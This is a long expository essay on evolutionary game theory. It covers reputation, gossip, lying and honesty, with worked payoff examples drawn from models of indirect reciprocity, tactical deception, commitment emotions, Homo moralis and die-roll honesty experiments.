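Cooperation needs a larger benefit when errors are more frequent. For simple standing and stern judging, Glynatsi and colleagues find that b/c must exceed 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − m)(1 − p)], where m is the chance that an intended act of help fails and p is the chance that observers take a refusal for help. They point out that defectors have a reason to cause this last error by misrepresenting what they did. If all three rates are 10%, b/c must exceed about 1.54, so the example with b = 3 easily meets the condition.

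Pacheco, Santos and Chalub found in 2006 that stern judging emerged from natural selection and mutation in their simulations, and *Stern-Judging* attributes the rule's success to its unambiguous verdicts. But according to Glynatsi and colleagues, its stable region is no larger than that of simple standing. Its advantage may be that mutants lose more by deviating from it. People's judgements seem broadly consistent with the four principles, but the evidence is mixed on whether they approve of refusing help to someone with a bad reputation.

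### When observers disagree

Models of the leading eight usually assume that everyone agrees on each person's reputation. But people see different events and sometimes misread what they see. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) therefore gave each simulated player a private list of who was good and bad. Players saw 90% of the interactions between others and mistook help for refusal, or refusal for help, 5% of the time.

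A single mistake could spread disagreement about reputations. If a donor wrongly believed that a recipient was bad and refused to help, observers who thought well of the recipient condemned the donor. These observers then judged others by their treatment of the donor and reached different conclusions from observers who had missed the incident.

Stern judging is especially vulnerable to this. Two observers who disagree about a recipient will also disagree about the donor, whatever the donor does. The one who thinks the recipient is good approves of helping and condemns refusing, while the other does the reverse. Suppose both see every act and each misreads 5% of them. They will then disagree about the donor 9.5% of the time if they agree about the recipient, and 90.5% of the time if they don't. Starting from complete agreement, they will disagree about roughly 44% of people after ten rounds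 of judgement, and eventually about half, the same as if they assigned reputations at random. A lower error rate would slow this process but not prevent it.

In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, stern judging ended up assigning reputations at random, and another norm, judging, labelled everyone bad. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) describes how judging can split a society into many hostile groups in a different setting, where everyone observes everyone.

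Simple standing and the two unnamed norms had another problem, which stern judging shared. All four give a bad player a good reputation for refusing to help another bad player, so unconditional defectors could earn good reputations by refusing to help one another. When defectors made up a third of the population, players using these norms considered them good between 31% and 50% of the time.

Hilbe and colleagues then let players copy more successful strategies, with each norm competing against unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection. Helping gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up. Players used four of the norms less than 1% of the time each. They used judging half the time, but it produced no cooperation because its users thought everyone bad. They used standing 30% of the time and staying 24%, with the same cycle of leniency, defection and recovery as in direct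 reciprocity.

Consistent standing did much better, lasting 89% of the time. But even then people often failed to cooperate, because they took a long time to resolve a disagreement and made new mistakes in the meantime. Once observers misread more than 5% of acts, cooperation fell below 70% even when everybody used consistent standing and saw every interaction. A larger benefit didn't solve the problem, because it made unconditional cooperation more successful, which allowed defectors to invade. Each norm also faced only two rivals in these simulations, and Hilbe and colleagues found that a mutant differing from consistent standing in a single verdict or action might invade.

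Several proposed mechanisms would bring private opinions back into agreement. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) adds rounds of gossip to its model, in which one randomly chosen person adopts another's opinions. Disagreement is greatest without gossip and disappears when gossip is unlimited. But agreement may come slowly. In a population of 100, each person would have to copy someone about 34 times to halve the disagreement, assuming nobody formed new opinions during that time. A trusted public source could bring everyone into agreement at once. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) also studies what happens when people align their opinions.

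Other repairs reduce the effect of each mistake. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) replaces good and bad with finer grades, and *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* has reputations change gradually. An observer who misreads 5% of acts will misjudge someone who always helps 5% of the time if they go by the latest act, but only about 0.1% of the time if they go by the majority of the last five. The drawback is that a person who stops helping keeps a good reputation for longer.

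Leniency is another possible way to reduce disagreement about reputations, and *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* examines it both in how people act and in how they judge. But when opinions are private, lenient judgement can also create disagreement. If observers forgive at random, some will forgive a person whom others still condemn.

Groups can have reputations too. In *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations*, all of the leading eight norms sustained substantial cooperation when the standard for judging groups was moderate. A relaxed standard made the reputation system more stable but did not help cooperation evolve when payoffs were low.

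These repairs still don't address disagreement about the norm itself. García and Traulsen object that standard models give everyone the same norm, although experiments show that people's norms vary. When norms differ, two observers with the same information may reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

### False reports

Gossip can align people's opinions, but it also lets them mislead one another. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* points out that almost all models and experiments assume honest gossip, although people often have a reason to lie. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* argues that gossip can explain cooperation only if it contains real information.

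A simplified illustration shows how much dishonesty the system can tolerate. Suppose a donor receives a report about the recipient with probability q, and each report is false with probability e. Donors refuse only those with a bad report, no one penalises them for doing so, and strangers get the benefit of the doubt. Someone who has helped then misses out only when a false report reaches the donor, so they receive help with probability 1 − qe. Someone who has refused to help misses out only when a true report reaches the donor, so they receive help with probability 1 − q(1 − e). The difference is q(1 − 2e), and helping pays when:

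q(1 − 2e) > c/b

With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 0.8, cooperation can last only if fewer than about 29% of reports are false. If reports reach every donor, the limit rises to one third, which matches the condition Glynatsi and colleagues derived for random assessment errors under simple standing and stern judging. If half of all reports are false, the reports contain no information and cooperation cannot last.

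Slander and undeserved praise do equal damage. If reports about helpers are false with probability s and reports about shirkers are false with probability t, the condition becomes q(1 − s − t) > c/b. People could therefore ruin the system just by covering for friends who shirk, even if no one slanders a helper. With q = 0.8 and c/b = 1/3, the condition fails once people cover for shirkers about 58% of the time.

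Gossipers may well want to lie. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* analyses gossip in terms of fitness interdependence, the extent to which one person's success affects another's. In the donation game, when a gossiper falsely praises a shirker, the shirker gains 3 and the listener loses 1. A gossiper with an equal stake in both people's success would therefore lie. Unless lying also brings a penalty, the gossiper benefits from honesty only if their stake in the listener is more than three times their stake in the shirker. Slandering a helper reverses these payoffs, so it benefits a gossiper who wants the helper to fail.

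Listeners can protect themselves by comparing reports. If 35% of reports are false, listeners who ask three people and believe the majority will be wrong only 28% of the time, which is just low enough for helping to be advantageous in the example. The reports must be independent, though, because three friends of the same shirker are no more reliable than one.

Listeners can also protect themselves from lies by ignoring what others tell them. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) discusses two simulation studies in which players could fake their own reputations or misrepresent those of others. Players tended to ignore outside information once it became unreliable. That left them with only their own experience, which is of no use with strangers.

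Experiments have produced mixed results, partly because they compare gossip with different alternatives. *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* reports that gossip helped. Testori, Hemelrijk and Beersma (2022), in *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*, objected that earlier studies had often compared gossip with having no reputations, so any benefit might have come from reputation rather than gossip. Earlier studies had also concentrated on gossip meant to help the listener. In their own experiment, gossip mostly reduced cooperation, and it helped only when people gossiped for the good of others. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* adds that many experiments test only the threat of gossip, or give gossipers no reason to lie. Those experiments can therefore show the effects of accurate gossip, but not whether gossip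 is usually accurate.

### Honesty as the reputation at stake

People judge one another's words as well as their deeds, so gossipers also risk their own reputations. *How online misinformation works* (2025) argues that false statements damage a speaker's reputation and accurate, relevant ones improve it. Speakers can limit the damage by saying "maybe", but hedged statements are less persuasive. People treat lies more harshly than honest mistakes, which gives liars a reason to claim they were mistaken. A false statement doesn't harm the speaker's reputation if nobody finds out it was false.

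Suppose an adviser earns 1 each time a client follows their advice, and meets the client again with probability w. A lie would bring an extra gain of g, but if the client discovers it, the adviser loses all later fees, which are worth w/(1 − w). If the client discovers a lie with probability k, honesty pays when:

g < kw/(1 − w)

At w = 0.9, an adviser who is certain to be found out has no reason to tell a lie worth less than 9 fees. If clients discover only half of all lies, the limit falls to 4.5. The prospect of losing future fees can therefore keep advisers truthful even when lying is as easy as telling the truth, but it doesn't deter lies worth more than the limit.

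Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a receiver who does not know whether an adviser is a friend with the same interests or an enemy with opposing ones. An enemy can build trust by telling the truth on small matters, then exploit that trust by lying about a large one. Once the receiver discovers the lie, the enemy has no credibility left.

For example, suppose a believed lie is worth 1 to the enemy today and 10 in a larger matter tomorrow. If the larger matter comes up with probability w, the enemy should tell the truth today whenever 10w > 1. Even an enemy who puts that probability at one in five will wait, because the expected value of lying tomorrow is 2.

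A record of honesty in small matters can be poor evidence that an adviser is a friend. Suppose 60% of advisers are friends and all enemies tell the truth at first. After one honest report, the receiver should still think the adviser has a 60% chance of being a friend. If half of the enemies lie in their first report, an honest report raises this chance to 75%. The receiver learns something from early honesty only if some enemies would already have lied. In Sobel's theory, credibility can grow because enemies sometimes reveal themselves by lying before the largest matter arises.

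People also punish liars directly, even when it costs them money. In *Truth or Consequences* (2003), the economists Jordi Brandts and Gary Charness let players announce their intended moves, and their partners could pay to punish them afterwards. Partners punished a selfish move more often when it followed a false announcement. Such punishment can deter lying even between people who meet only once. Gossiping about a liar requires less sacrifice, though *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* warns that it carries risks if the liar finds out who gossiped.

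But gossip about honesty may itself be dishonest. Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2022), in *A Reputation Game Simulation*, modelled this with computer agents who talk only about how honest they and the others are. Each agent tells the truth with a fixed probability and tries to appear as honest as possible. Listeners judge a statement by the speaker's reputation and by how well it fits what they already believe, so liars say something close to what they think their listeners believe. They also praise agents who speak well of them and criticise those who don't. Most liars have a 10% chance of giving themselves away by "blushing".

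In these simulations, dishonest agents sometimes supported one another's reputations, which Enßlin and colleagues call deception symbiosis. Echo chambers also formed, and the opinions of whole groups could stop changing. The agents have limited memory, so they store summaries of what they have heard rather than every statement. Enßlin and colleagues caution that some effects may be artefacts of their modelling choices. They also keep each agent's strategy fixed, so the simulations show how liars can gain a reputation for honesty but not whether lying would spread.

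### Lying about past behaviour

Hartvigsen (2026), in *The Evolution of Lying in a Spatially-Explicit Prisoner's Dilemma Model*, models the evolution of truthfulness. The model places 1,600 individuals on a square grid that wraps around at its edges. Each individual plays its four neighbours twice per round, with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In the main simulations, individuals play a form of tit-for-tat, copying the move each neighbour claims to have made last. A lying neighbour reports the opposite of what it did. After each round, each individual is replaced by one of its four neighbours, more likely one with a higher score. Mutation then raises or lowers the probability of telling the truth by 0.05 in one case out of ten.

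Populations that started with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors became truthful cooperators if their initial probability of telling the truth was 0.75 or more, and lying defectors if it was below about 0.7. This threshold is close to the 29% limit on false reports only by coincidence, since that limit depends on the chosen values of q, b and c. Truthful cooperators scored 24 points a round and lying defectors scored 20. The liars did nearly as well because each deceived its neighbours into cooperating in half of its games, and they deceived it in the other half.

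Hartvigsen calls both final populations stable because any further change in truthfulness would lower the average score. That does not make them evolutionarily stable, since defection in the one-shot donation game also lowers the average score and still spreads. Hartvigsen concludes from an invasion analysis that a single lying defector could take over a population of truthful cooperators, while nothing could invade a population of lying defectors, but then states in the discussion that neither population can be invaded. The main simulations cannot resolve this contradiction, because truthfulness mutates in them but the tendency to cooperate or defect does not, so no new defectors could appear once the original ones had gone.

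The link between cooperation and honesty also depends partly on how the model defines a lie. A cooperator that lies tells its neighbours that it defected, which makes them defect against it, so it benefits from telling the truth. Real cooperators might lie in ways that help them more, for example by exaggerating how much they helped. The model appears in a single preprint, with three runs for each combination of settings, and its agents can play only tit-for-tat or a fixed move. It is better evidence that honesty and cooperation can reinforce each other than it is for the exact threshold or the claim of stability.

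*Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) concludes that cooperation can also favour dishonesty. Tactical deception means misrepresenting the state of the world to another individual, for example by hiding one's past behaviour. Conditional cooperation makes hiding a defection worthwhile because it rewards those who seem to cooperate. If everyone defected, there would be no point in hiding it.

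Their model has three types: conditional cooperators, honest defectors and deceivers, who defect but pay a cost d to conceal it. Conditional cooperators mistakenly help 20% of honest defectors. Let u be the probability that a deception succeeds. With b = 3, c = 1 and d = 0.3, these are the payoffs in a population consisting almost entirely of conditional cooperators:

| Type | Deceptions succeed 50% of the time | Deceptions succeed 80% of the time |
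|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 2 | 2 |
| Deceiver | 1.5 | 2.22 |
| Honest defector | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Deceivers can invade when u exceeds about 71%. Once they have replaced the cooperators, they have nobody left to deceive. Honest defectors then do better because concealment lowers the deceivers' fitness, so they take over, leaving a population with neither cooperation nor deception.

Conditional cooperators and deceivers can coexist if deception becomes less effective as it becomes more common, perhaps because cooperators learn to recognise it. In McNally and Jackson's simplest case, the effectiveness of deception, u, equals one minus the share of deceivers. The population in the example then settles at about 60% conditional cooperators and 40% deceivers, each with an average payoff of roughly 0.94, compared with 2 under full cooperation. Honest defectors would get only 0.36, so they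 can't invade. The share of deceivers rises if helping reduces the helper's payoff more, or if deceiving reduces the deceiver's payoff less, up to the point where honest defectors take over.

McNally and Jackson predicted from this that primates with more kinds of cooperation would deceive each other more often. They scored 24 species from 0 to 3 according to whether they formed coalitions, shared food and helped care for others' young. Species with higher scores had more recorded deception, both in free-ranging animals (p = 0.010) and when the data included captive ones (p = 0.005). The analysis controlled for relatedness between species, relative neocortex size and the amount of research on each species. Neocortex size had no significant effect of its own.

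The records are almost all anecdotes, and McNally and Jackson regard the result as initial support for their hypothesis rather than an authoritative test. The counts also include deception that has little to do with cooperation. *Deception as a Derived Function of Language* describes a chimpanzee that heard a rival approaching from behind and rearranged its lips to hide a fearful grin before turning round. This may have helped it in the confrontation, but it was not posing as a cooperator to get help. A stronger test would check whether deception during cooperative exchanges is more common when helping requires a greater sacrifice, as the model predicts.

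## Why evolution might build lasting dispositions instead of calculation

None of the strategies described so far requires a person to care about cooperation. Someone who felt neither gratitude nor guilt could return favours and protect a good reputation out of self-interest, and cheat whenever nobody would find out. *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* (2016) calls this a calculated Machiavellian strategy. Yet people leave tips in towns they will never visit again, and many feel bad about lies that nobody will discover.

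These people seem to have cooperative dispositions, which are lasting tendencies to cooperate or tell the truth without recalculating their self-interest in each case. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas, like Sober, thinks natural selection can favour real concern for others. He objects to the choice sociobiologists have offered between morality as selfish calculation and morality as real altruism that selection did not produce. If he is right, people who feel real concern must gain something that careful calculators do not.

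### Emotions that regulate exchange

Trivers credited several emotions with keeping exchanges of help going. Gratitude makes people return favours, especially ones that required a large sacrifice. Anger stops a helper from giving endlessly to someone who never gives back, and it may frighten the cheat into behaving better. Guilt prompts a cheat to make amends before a useful relationship ends.

The accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players shows how guilt could help. If the player who slipped accepts one retaliation without answering it, the payoffs are 3 and −1 in the first round, −1 and 3 in the next, and 2 each from then on, instead of the average of 1 each would get if they kept retaliating. Guilt may also prevent offences. O'Connor notes in *Guilt, Games, and Evolution* that anticipating guilt deters wrongdoing, and that guilt-prone people tend to cooperate more and violate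 fewer norms.

A calculator who valued future exchanges could make amends too, so this argument explains the behaviour better than the feeling. Calculation cannot replace anger as easily. A calculator will refuse to help a cheat, because refusing saves effort and resources. But a calculator will not sacrifice anything to punish a cheat they will never meet again, and a cheat who knows this has no reason to fear them. An angry person might punish the cheat anyway.

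### Emotions as commitments that others can detect

The economist Robert Frank argued in 1988 that emotions are useful because they commit people to acts that will not be in their interest when the time comes. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating can credibly promise not to, and so receives offers that someone known to calculate their own advantage would not. This works only if other people can detect the emotion, perhaps from a blush or a tone of voice that is hard to fake.

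Mimics are the obvious problem. Suppose strangers meet once, judge each other's sincerity, and then play the donation game. People with a conscience help anyone who seems sincere, while mimics try to seem sincere but never help. Let h be the probability that a person with a conscience passes for sincere, and m the probability that a mimic does. When nearly everyone has a conscience, such people average h(b − c), and a rare mimic averages mb. Conscience resists mimicry when:

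h(b − c) > mb, or m/h < 1 − c/b

Suppose cooperating gives the partner b = 3 and takes c = 1 from the cooperator. Conscience can then resist mimics only if they pass for sincere less than two thirds as often as sincere people do. For example, if nearly everyone has a conscience, and sincere people pass with probability h = 0.9 and mimics with probability m = 0.3, people with a conscience average 1.8 and mimics average 0.9. If mimics improve until m = 0.7, they average 2.1 and spread. Conscience also has trouble getting started, because even at m = 0.3 it does better than mimicry only once more than a quarter of the population has it.

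Frank expected some mimics to survive because scrutiny takes effort. Suppose that checking a partner's true type reduces a person's payoff by 0.1, and that people with a conscience help everyone they have not checked. A check saves 1 if the partner is a mimic, so it is worthwhile only when more than 10% of partners are mimics. Below that share, nobody checks and mimics multiply. The two types balance when about 10% of the population are mimics and about 37% of people with a conscience check their partners. Both types then have an average payoff of 1.7.

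People do have some ability to detect cooperators. *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* cites experiments in which people who had met and talked predicted each other's choices in a prisoner's dilemma better than chance. In other studies, observers beat chance when predicting the choices of game show contestants, or when judging from a single photograph. But mimics can still spread when observers do better than chance. If observers believed 80% of sincere people and 60% of mimics, for example, mimics would average 1.8 and sincere people 1.6.

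Frank's argument therefore depends on how well people can read one another. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012) reviews earlier theoretical work showing that, when people meet at random, selection usually favours something other than pure self-interest if they know each other's preferences, but favours self-interest if they don't.

### Choosing partners and being chosen

People who can choose their partners must also compete to be chosen. Suppose the best hunter in a village catches 10 kg of meat and gives his partner 2 kg, while a weaker hunter catches 6 kg and gives his partner 3 kg. Anyone free to choose would hunt with the weaker one. In a field study of the Martu, an Aboriginal people of Western Australia, the hunters chosen most often for cooperative hunts were the generous ones, not the most skilled.

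Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber argued in 2013 that choice of partners explains why people prefer fair outcomes. If two equally useful people can both find other partners, someone who demands much more than half will lose the partnership, and someone who accepts much less than half gives up more than they need to. A preference for equal shares helps a person avoid both mistakes.

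Someone who calculates could still share fairly for as long as sharing attracted partners, but *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* argues that people also consider why someone was generous. A hunter who shares only to get invited back may stop sharing on the last hunt, whereas one who dislikes cheating probably won't. People who understand this when choosing partners will look for signs of motive, such as effort. When participants read hypothetical foraging stories, they thought better of people who gave up a lot to provide a little food than of people who gave up almost nothing to provide a lot.

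If those choosing partners judge motives accurately, the best way to appear to have a conscience is to have one. Frank's argument depends on the same premise, so partner choice increases the reward for sincerity but doesn't solve the problem of mimics.

Competition for partners encourages fairness when both sides have alternatives and need each other about equally. In an experiment where only some participants could replace their co-players, those participants gave much less help than they received. When the need is unequal, the weaker party may learn to put up with unfairness.

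### Misjudging who is watching

Someone who cheats only when they think nobody is watching will sometimes be wrong. The group may exclude them if they are seen, whereas mistakenly thinking they are being watched only makes them honest when they didn't need to be. If the first mistake does more harm, a disposition to behave well whether or not anyone is watching might do better than case-by-case judgement.

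Suppose a cheat gains 1 each time and loses 20 if discovered, so that cheating is worthwhile only when the risk of discovery is below 5%. The true risk is 2% on some occasions, when cheating gains 0.6 on average, and 8% on others, when it loses 0.6 on average. Someone who calculates but believes the risk is always 2% will cheat every time. If the riskier occasions are more common, that person will do worse than someone who never cheats.

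But a calculator who knew about this mistake would use the average risk instead, and would also stop cheating if it exceeded 5%. So uncertainty favours a disposition only if calculators also tend to underestimate what they stand to lose. *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* gives two reasons to think that humans do: they prefer immediate gains, and they fail to foresee many of the later benefits of generosity. It gives little weight to the mental effort that a disposition saves, because people are already good at predicting one another. On this account, honour is a shortcut that compensates for human weaknesses, so a better forecaster might need it less.

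### How much morality selection favours

Alger and Weibull found that moral preferences can evolve even when nobody can detect them. In their model, people act on preferences that can differ from self-interest, but their material payoffs determine how many offspring or imitators they have.

Write π(x, y) for the payoff from doing x when one's partner does y. The people whom Alger and Weibull call *Homo moralis* choose x to maximise:

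(1 − k)π(x, y) + kπ(x, x)

The first part is ordinary self-interest. The second, weighted by k, is what each person would get if everyone did x. At k = 0 a person is purely selfish, and at k = 1 they do only what would be best if everyone did it, which Alger and Weibull compare to Kant's categorical imperative.

In the donation game, let B be what the person receives from their partner. Cooperating is worth (1 − k)(B − c) + k(b − c), and defecting is worth (1 − k)B, since universal defection pays 0. Subtracting the second from the first leaves kb − c, so the person cooperates when:

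k > c/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, someone who gives the universal rule a weight k of more than one third will cooperate. This is Hamilton's rule with k in place of relatedness. The partner's choice doesn't affect the calculation, so in a single round such a person would help even a partner who was certain to defect.

Alger and Weibull's main result is that evolution favours the k that equals the degree of assortment, r. Here r is the probability that a rare type meets its own kind because of assortment and not by chance. A game in which people choose how much help to give shows why k should be neither lower nor higher. Suppose an amount of help x brings the partner 3x and costs the helper x²/2. A person with moral weight k then gives 3k. At r = 1/3, these are the average payoffs in a population where nearly everyone has k = 1/3:

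| Type | Help given | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Usual type, k = 1/3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Rare selfish type, k = 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Rare, more moral type, k = 2/3 | 2 | 2 |

The selfish type avoids the loss that comes from helping, but it meets its own kind a third of the time and gets nothing from them. The more moral type receives more from its own kind, but not enough to make up for the extra help it gives to everyone else. If everyone had k = 1, they would all average 4.5, but less generous types would then spread.

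The result specifies behaviour more precisely than motives. In the donation game, every k above one third leads to the same choice, so selection does not favour one over another. Alger and Weibull accept that some other type can always behave exactly like the favoured one and earn the same payoff. They also treat assortment as given. It can arise when people inherit or learn their preferences from common ancestors and then meet relatives, neighbours or others who share their culture. Where people meet at random, r is 0 and selection in the model again favours pure selfishness.

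*The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations* (Avataneo, Norman and Persico, 2025) builds on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgement rests on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In the model, each of these adds psychological rewards or penalties to the payoffs of a game with two choices. Players meet at random and, in the main version, can see one another's moral principles. Different principles can then be stable in the same game, so moral variety need not be temporary.

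Avataneo and colleagues use the term moral overdrive for preferences in which the moral part completely outweighs the payoffs. Each of the five principles can be stable in moral overdrive in at least one game. But moral overdrive does not raise average fitness in any game above what people would get at the Nash equilibrium without morality.

Defectors would invade any population whose members felt a duty to help regardless of the payoffs. Moral principles can still raise fitness when payoffs keep some influence on behavior, and a code containing only fairness or only loyalty is enough to achieve every improvement that a stable code could bring. Even *Homo moralis* with k = 1 considers payoffs, by asking what each person would receive if everyone acted the same way.

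### Cooperating with those who seem alike

*Homo moralis* needs assortment because it treats all partners the same. The simulated agents in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) instead try to infer what their partners value. Each agent values its own payoff, and values another player's payoff in proportion to how strongly it believes that player follows the same rule.

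Let p be that belief. In the donation game, helping changes the agent's utility by pb − c, so the agent helps when p > c/b. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues start the belief at 50%, which is above the threshold of one third in our example, so two of these agents begin by helping each other.

The agents then revise their beliefs using Bayes' rule, which makes early acts especially important. Suppose 2.5% of intended acts go wrong, and the agent initially splits the remaining 50% of its belief equally between selfish players and unconditional altruists. If the partner's first act is a refusal, p falls to about 5%, and the agent stops helping. But if the partner helps twice and then refuses, p is still about 66%, because the refusal is now more likely to be a mistake than a sign of selfishness. Generous tit-for-tat, by contrast, forgives with the same probability whatever the partner did earlier.

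Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the agents in populations of ten, in games whose payoffs and choices changed every round. The agents became the most common type once pairs played at least three rounds together. With nine rounds, they did better than selfish players as long as fewer than about 30% of acts went wrong. They could also cooperate with partners they met only once, if they had watched those partners deal with others. In that setting they survived even when more than 20% of acts went wrong, but selfish players took over once observers misperceived 7.5% of what they saw. Disagreement between observers also undermined most of the leading eight norms.

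The agents also did well in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift and extortion. Older cooperative strategies broke down when more than 10% of moves were mistakes, while the new agents kept working at error rates two to three times as high.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake this disposition without adopting it, because the only evidence for it is the behaviour it causes. A player who merely looked like a cooperator would lose trust after a few defections. This argument works well against mimics who rely on appearances, but less well against Sobel's patient enemy, who behaves well in small matters and cheats in a large one. The selfish players in these simulations maximise only their immediate payoff, so none of them builds trust to exploit later. The agents also start out aware of every type of rival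 they could face, whereas real people meet kinds of cheat they have never imagined.

### What people do when cheating is safe

In many experiments, people pass up money that they could safely have taken. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, gathered average figures from earlier reviews to compare with their own findings on lying. For each dollar at stake, people gave up:

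| Situation | What a purely selfish person would do | Average amount given up |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing money with someone who has no say | Keep everything | 28 cents |
| Deciding how much to return to someone who trusted them with money | Return nothing | 38 cents |
| Responding to an offer that they can accept or veto | Accept any positive offer | Less than 16 cents |
| Reporting a private die roll or similar event for payment | Report the best result | 38 cents |

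The third row is relevant to the argument about anger. Rejecting an insulting offer leaves both players with nothing, so it makes sense as punishment but not as a way to earn money.

The last row comes from *Preferences for Truth-telling*, in which Abeler and colleagues combined 90 studies of 44,390 people in 47 countries. Each participant saw the result of a random event such as a die roll, reported it, and received more money for a higher report. Nobody else could check an individual report, but researchers could compare a group's average with what chance would produce. On a scale where honest reports would average 0 and the most profitable lies would average 1, the actual average was 0.234, so people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a die paid a dollar for each spot, people would receive about $4.09 on average, compared with $3.50 if everyone were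 honest and $6 if everyone reported a six.

This reluctance persisted when the payoffs were up to 500 times larger and when people made as many as 50 reports. In almost a dozen of the studies, the money came from another participant instead of the experimenter, and people behaved much the same. But we cannot tell from group averages how many people lied.

Abeler and colleagues then ran experiments with more than 1,600 new subjects to find out why people hold back from lying. In one, subjects drew from an urn in which either 10% or 60% of the results were wins. The share of people who lied to claim a win was almost 30 percentage points higher with the 60% urn. If people had only a fixed dislike of lying, the urn's contents would have made no difference. Concern about looking dishonest would explain the change, because a claim to have won is less suspicious when wins are common.

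In another experiment, a computer recorded the true result, so the researchers could identify each lie but not link it to a name. Subjects exaggerated less than when the result was private. Changing what they believed about other people's reports had no effect, which counts against the idea that they were copying what they thought was normal.

Only two of the models that Abeler and colleagues considered were consistent with the evidence. Both assume that people want to be honest and also want to seem honest. Wanting to seem honest cannot explain the results by itself, because it often predicts that everyone will give the same report, which never happened. The combination fits the evolutionary arguments well. People care about their reputation even where it can bring them nothing, and they also dislike lying whether or not anyone is watching.

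### Misfiring habit or adaptation?

These results do not show that honesty in a laboratory helps anyone reproduce. An adaptation is a trait that spread or persisted because of its past effects on reproduction, whereas behaviour is adaptive if it increases reproduction in present conditions. A taste for sugar is an adaptation, but it harms many people who live where sugar is cheap. Conversely, wearing glasses may save a short-sighted driver's life, although people did not evolve to wear them.

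Some researchers think that one-shot cooperation is a misfire of a disposition that evolved for repeated encounters. On this view, people's ancestors lived in small groups where they nearly always met again, and their descendants carry the resulting habit of cooperating into anonymous experiments. Some of the habit may also come from each person's upbringing rather than their genes.

Others think people are disposed to help cooperators and punish cheats even at a lasting loss to themselves. They call this disposition strong reciprocity and regard it as an adaptation in its own right. In their models, a small number of strong reciprocators could invade a selfish population under conditions they consider plausible for early humans.

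Another, simpler possible explanation is that people can rarely be certain they will never meet someone again. Suppose partners play tit-for-tat, and w is 0.9 if the relationship continues. If they meet only once, cooperating earns 1 less than defecting. In a lasting relationship, defecting throughout earns 3, while cooperating earns 20. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected payoff unless the chance that this is the only meeting exceeds 17/18, or about 94%.

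That figure assumes the defector never corrects the mistake. If they start cooperating in the second round and accept one retaliation, they lose 1.7 instead of 17, and the limit falls to about 63%. Someone who calculated their own interest and knew the odds would also cooperate below these limits, so kindness to an apparent stranger may be neither a mistake nor a sacrifice.

The experiments only partly separate these explanations. Dal Bó's subjects rarely cooperated when there was no chance of another round, so people do not carry a habit of cooperation into every one-shot game. But people's reluctance to lie lasted through dozens of reports, which makes confusion about the rules an unlikely explanation. A deeply rooted misfire could still last as long as a disposition that evolved for one-shot meetings. To choose between the two, researchers would need to know how often early humans dealt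 with people they would never see again, and whether the conditions in the models of strong reciprocity held.

### Self-deception

Trivers also proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. Someone who believes a falsehood won't show the nervousness that can give a liar away. Similarly, people who sincerely think they are moral may more easily convince others that they are, and so may be trusted more than they deserve.

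In McNally and Jackson's example, deceivers could invade a population of conditional cooperators if self-deception raised the success rate of their deceptions from 60% to 75%, unless the false beliefs did enough harm to cancel the gain. Self-deception would also undermine Frank's account of commitment, because a self-deceived person may make a promise sincerely, show every sign of meaning it, and still find a reason to break it later.

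People's small lies in die-roll experiments fit this idea. Even though nobody can check their reports, people misreport more when they could have misread the die or when the lie also benefits someone else. They seem to want an excuse they can believe themselves.

*The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* argues instead that people cannot keep track of what every potential partner thinks of them, so they judge their own conduct as a partner would and try to keep a good opinion of themselves. In this account, self-image mainly restrains cheating, whereas in Trivers's it helps people get away with it. Both accounts predict that people will cheat a little and excuse it, so a better test would be whether people who believe their own excuses convince others more than those who know they are lying.

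## What evolutionary stability can and cannot justify in moral norms

Evolution might explain why people hold norms of fairness, honesty and returning favours, give each person a reason to follow those norms, or show that the norms are right. These are three separate claims, and each needs its own argument. For example, a historian can explain why a country kept slaves without giving anyone a reason to keep them, let alone showing that slavery was right.

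### Fairness as an evolved equilibrium

The philosopher Brian Skyrms tried in 1996 to explain why equal shares seem so obviously fair. *New Social Contract Theory* (2023) describes the game he used, in which two people each demand part of a resource. If the demands add up to no more than the whole resource, both people get what they asked for. Otherwise both do worse, and in the simplest version they get nothing. Any two demands that add up to exactly the whole form a Nash equilibrium, including 90% and 10%, so self-interest alone does not single out equal shares.

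D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, examine a version in which people can demand 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. Demanding half is the only ESS among these strategies. But a population can also settle into an equal mixture of modest people, who demand 1/3, and greedy people, who demand 2/3. Both groups average 1/3, because the modest always get 1/3, while the greedy get 2/3 from modest partners and nothing from each other. A rare person who demanded half would succeed only with modest partners and average 1/4, so demanding half could not spread.

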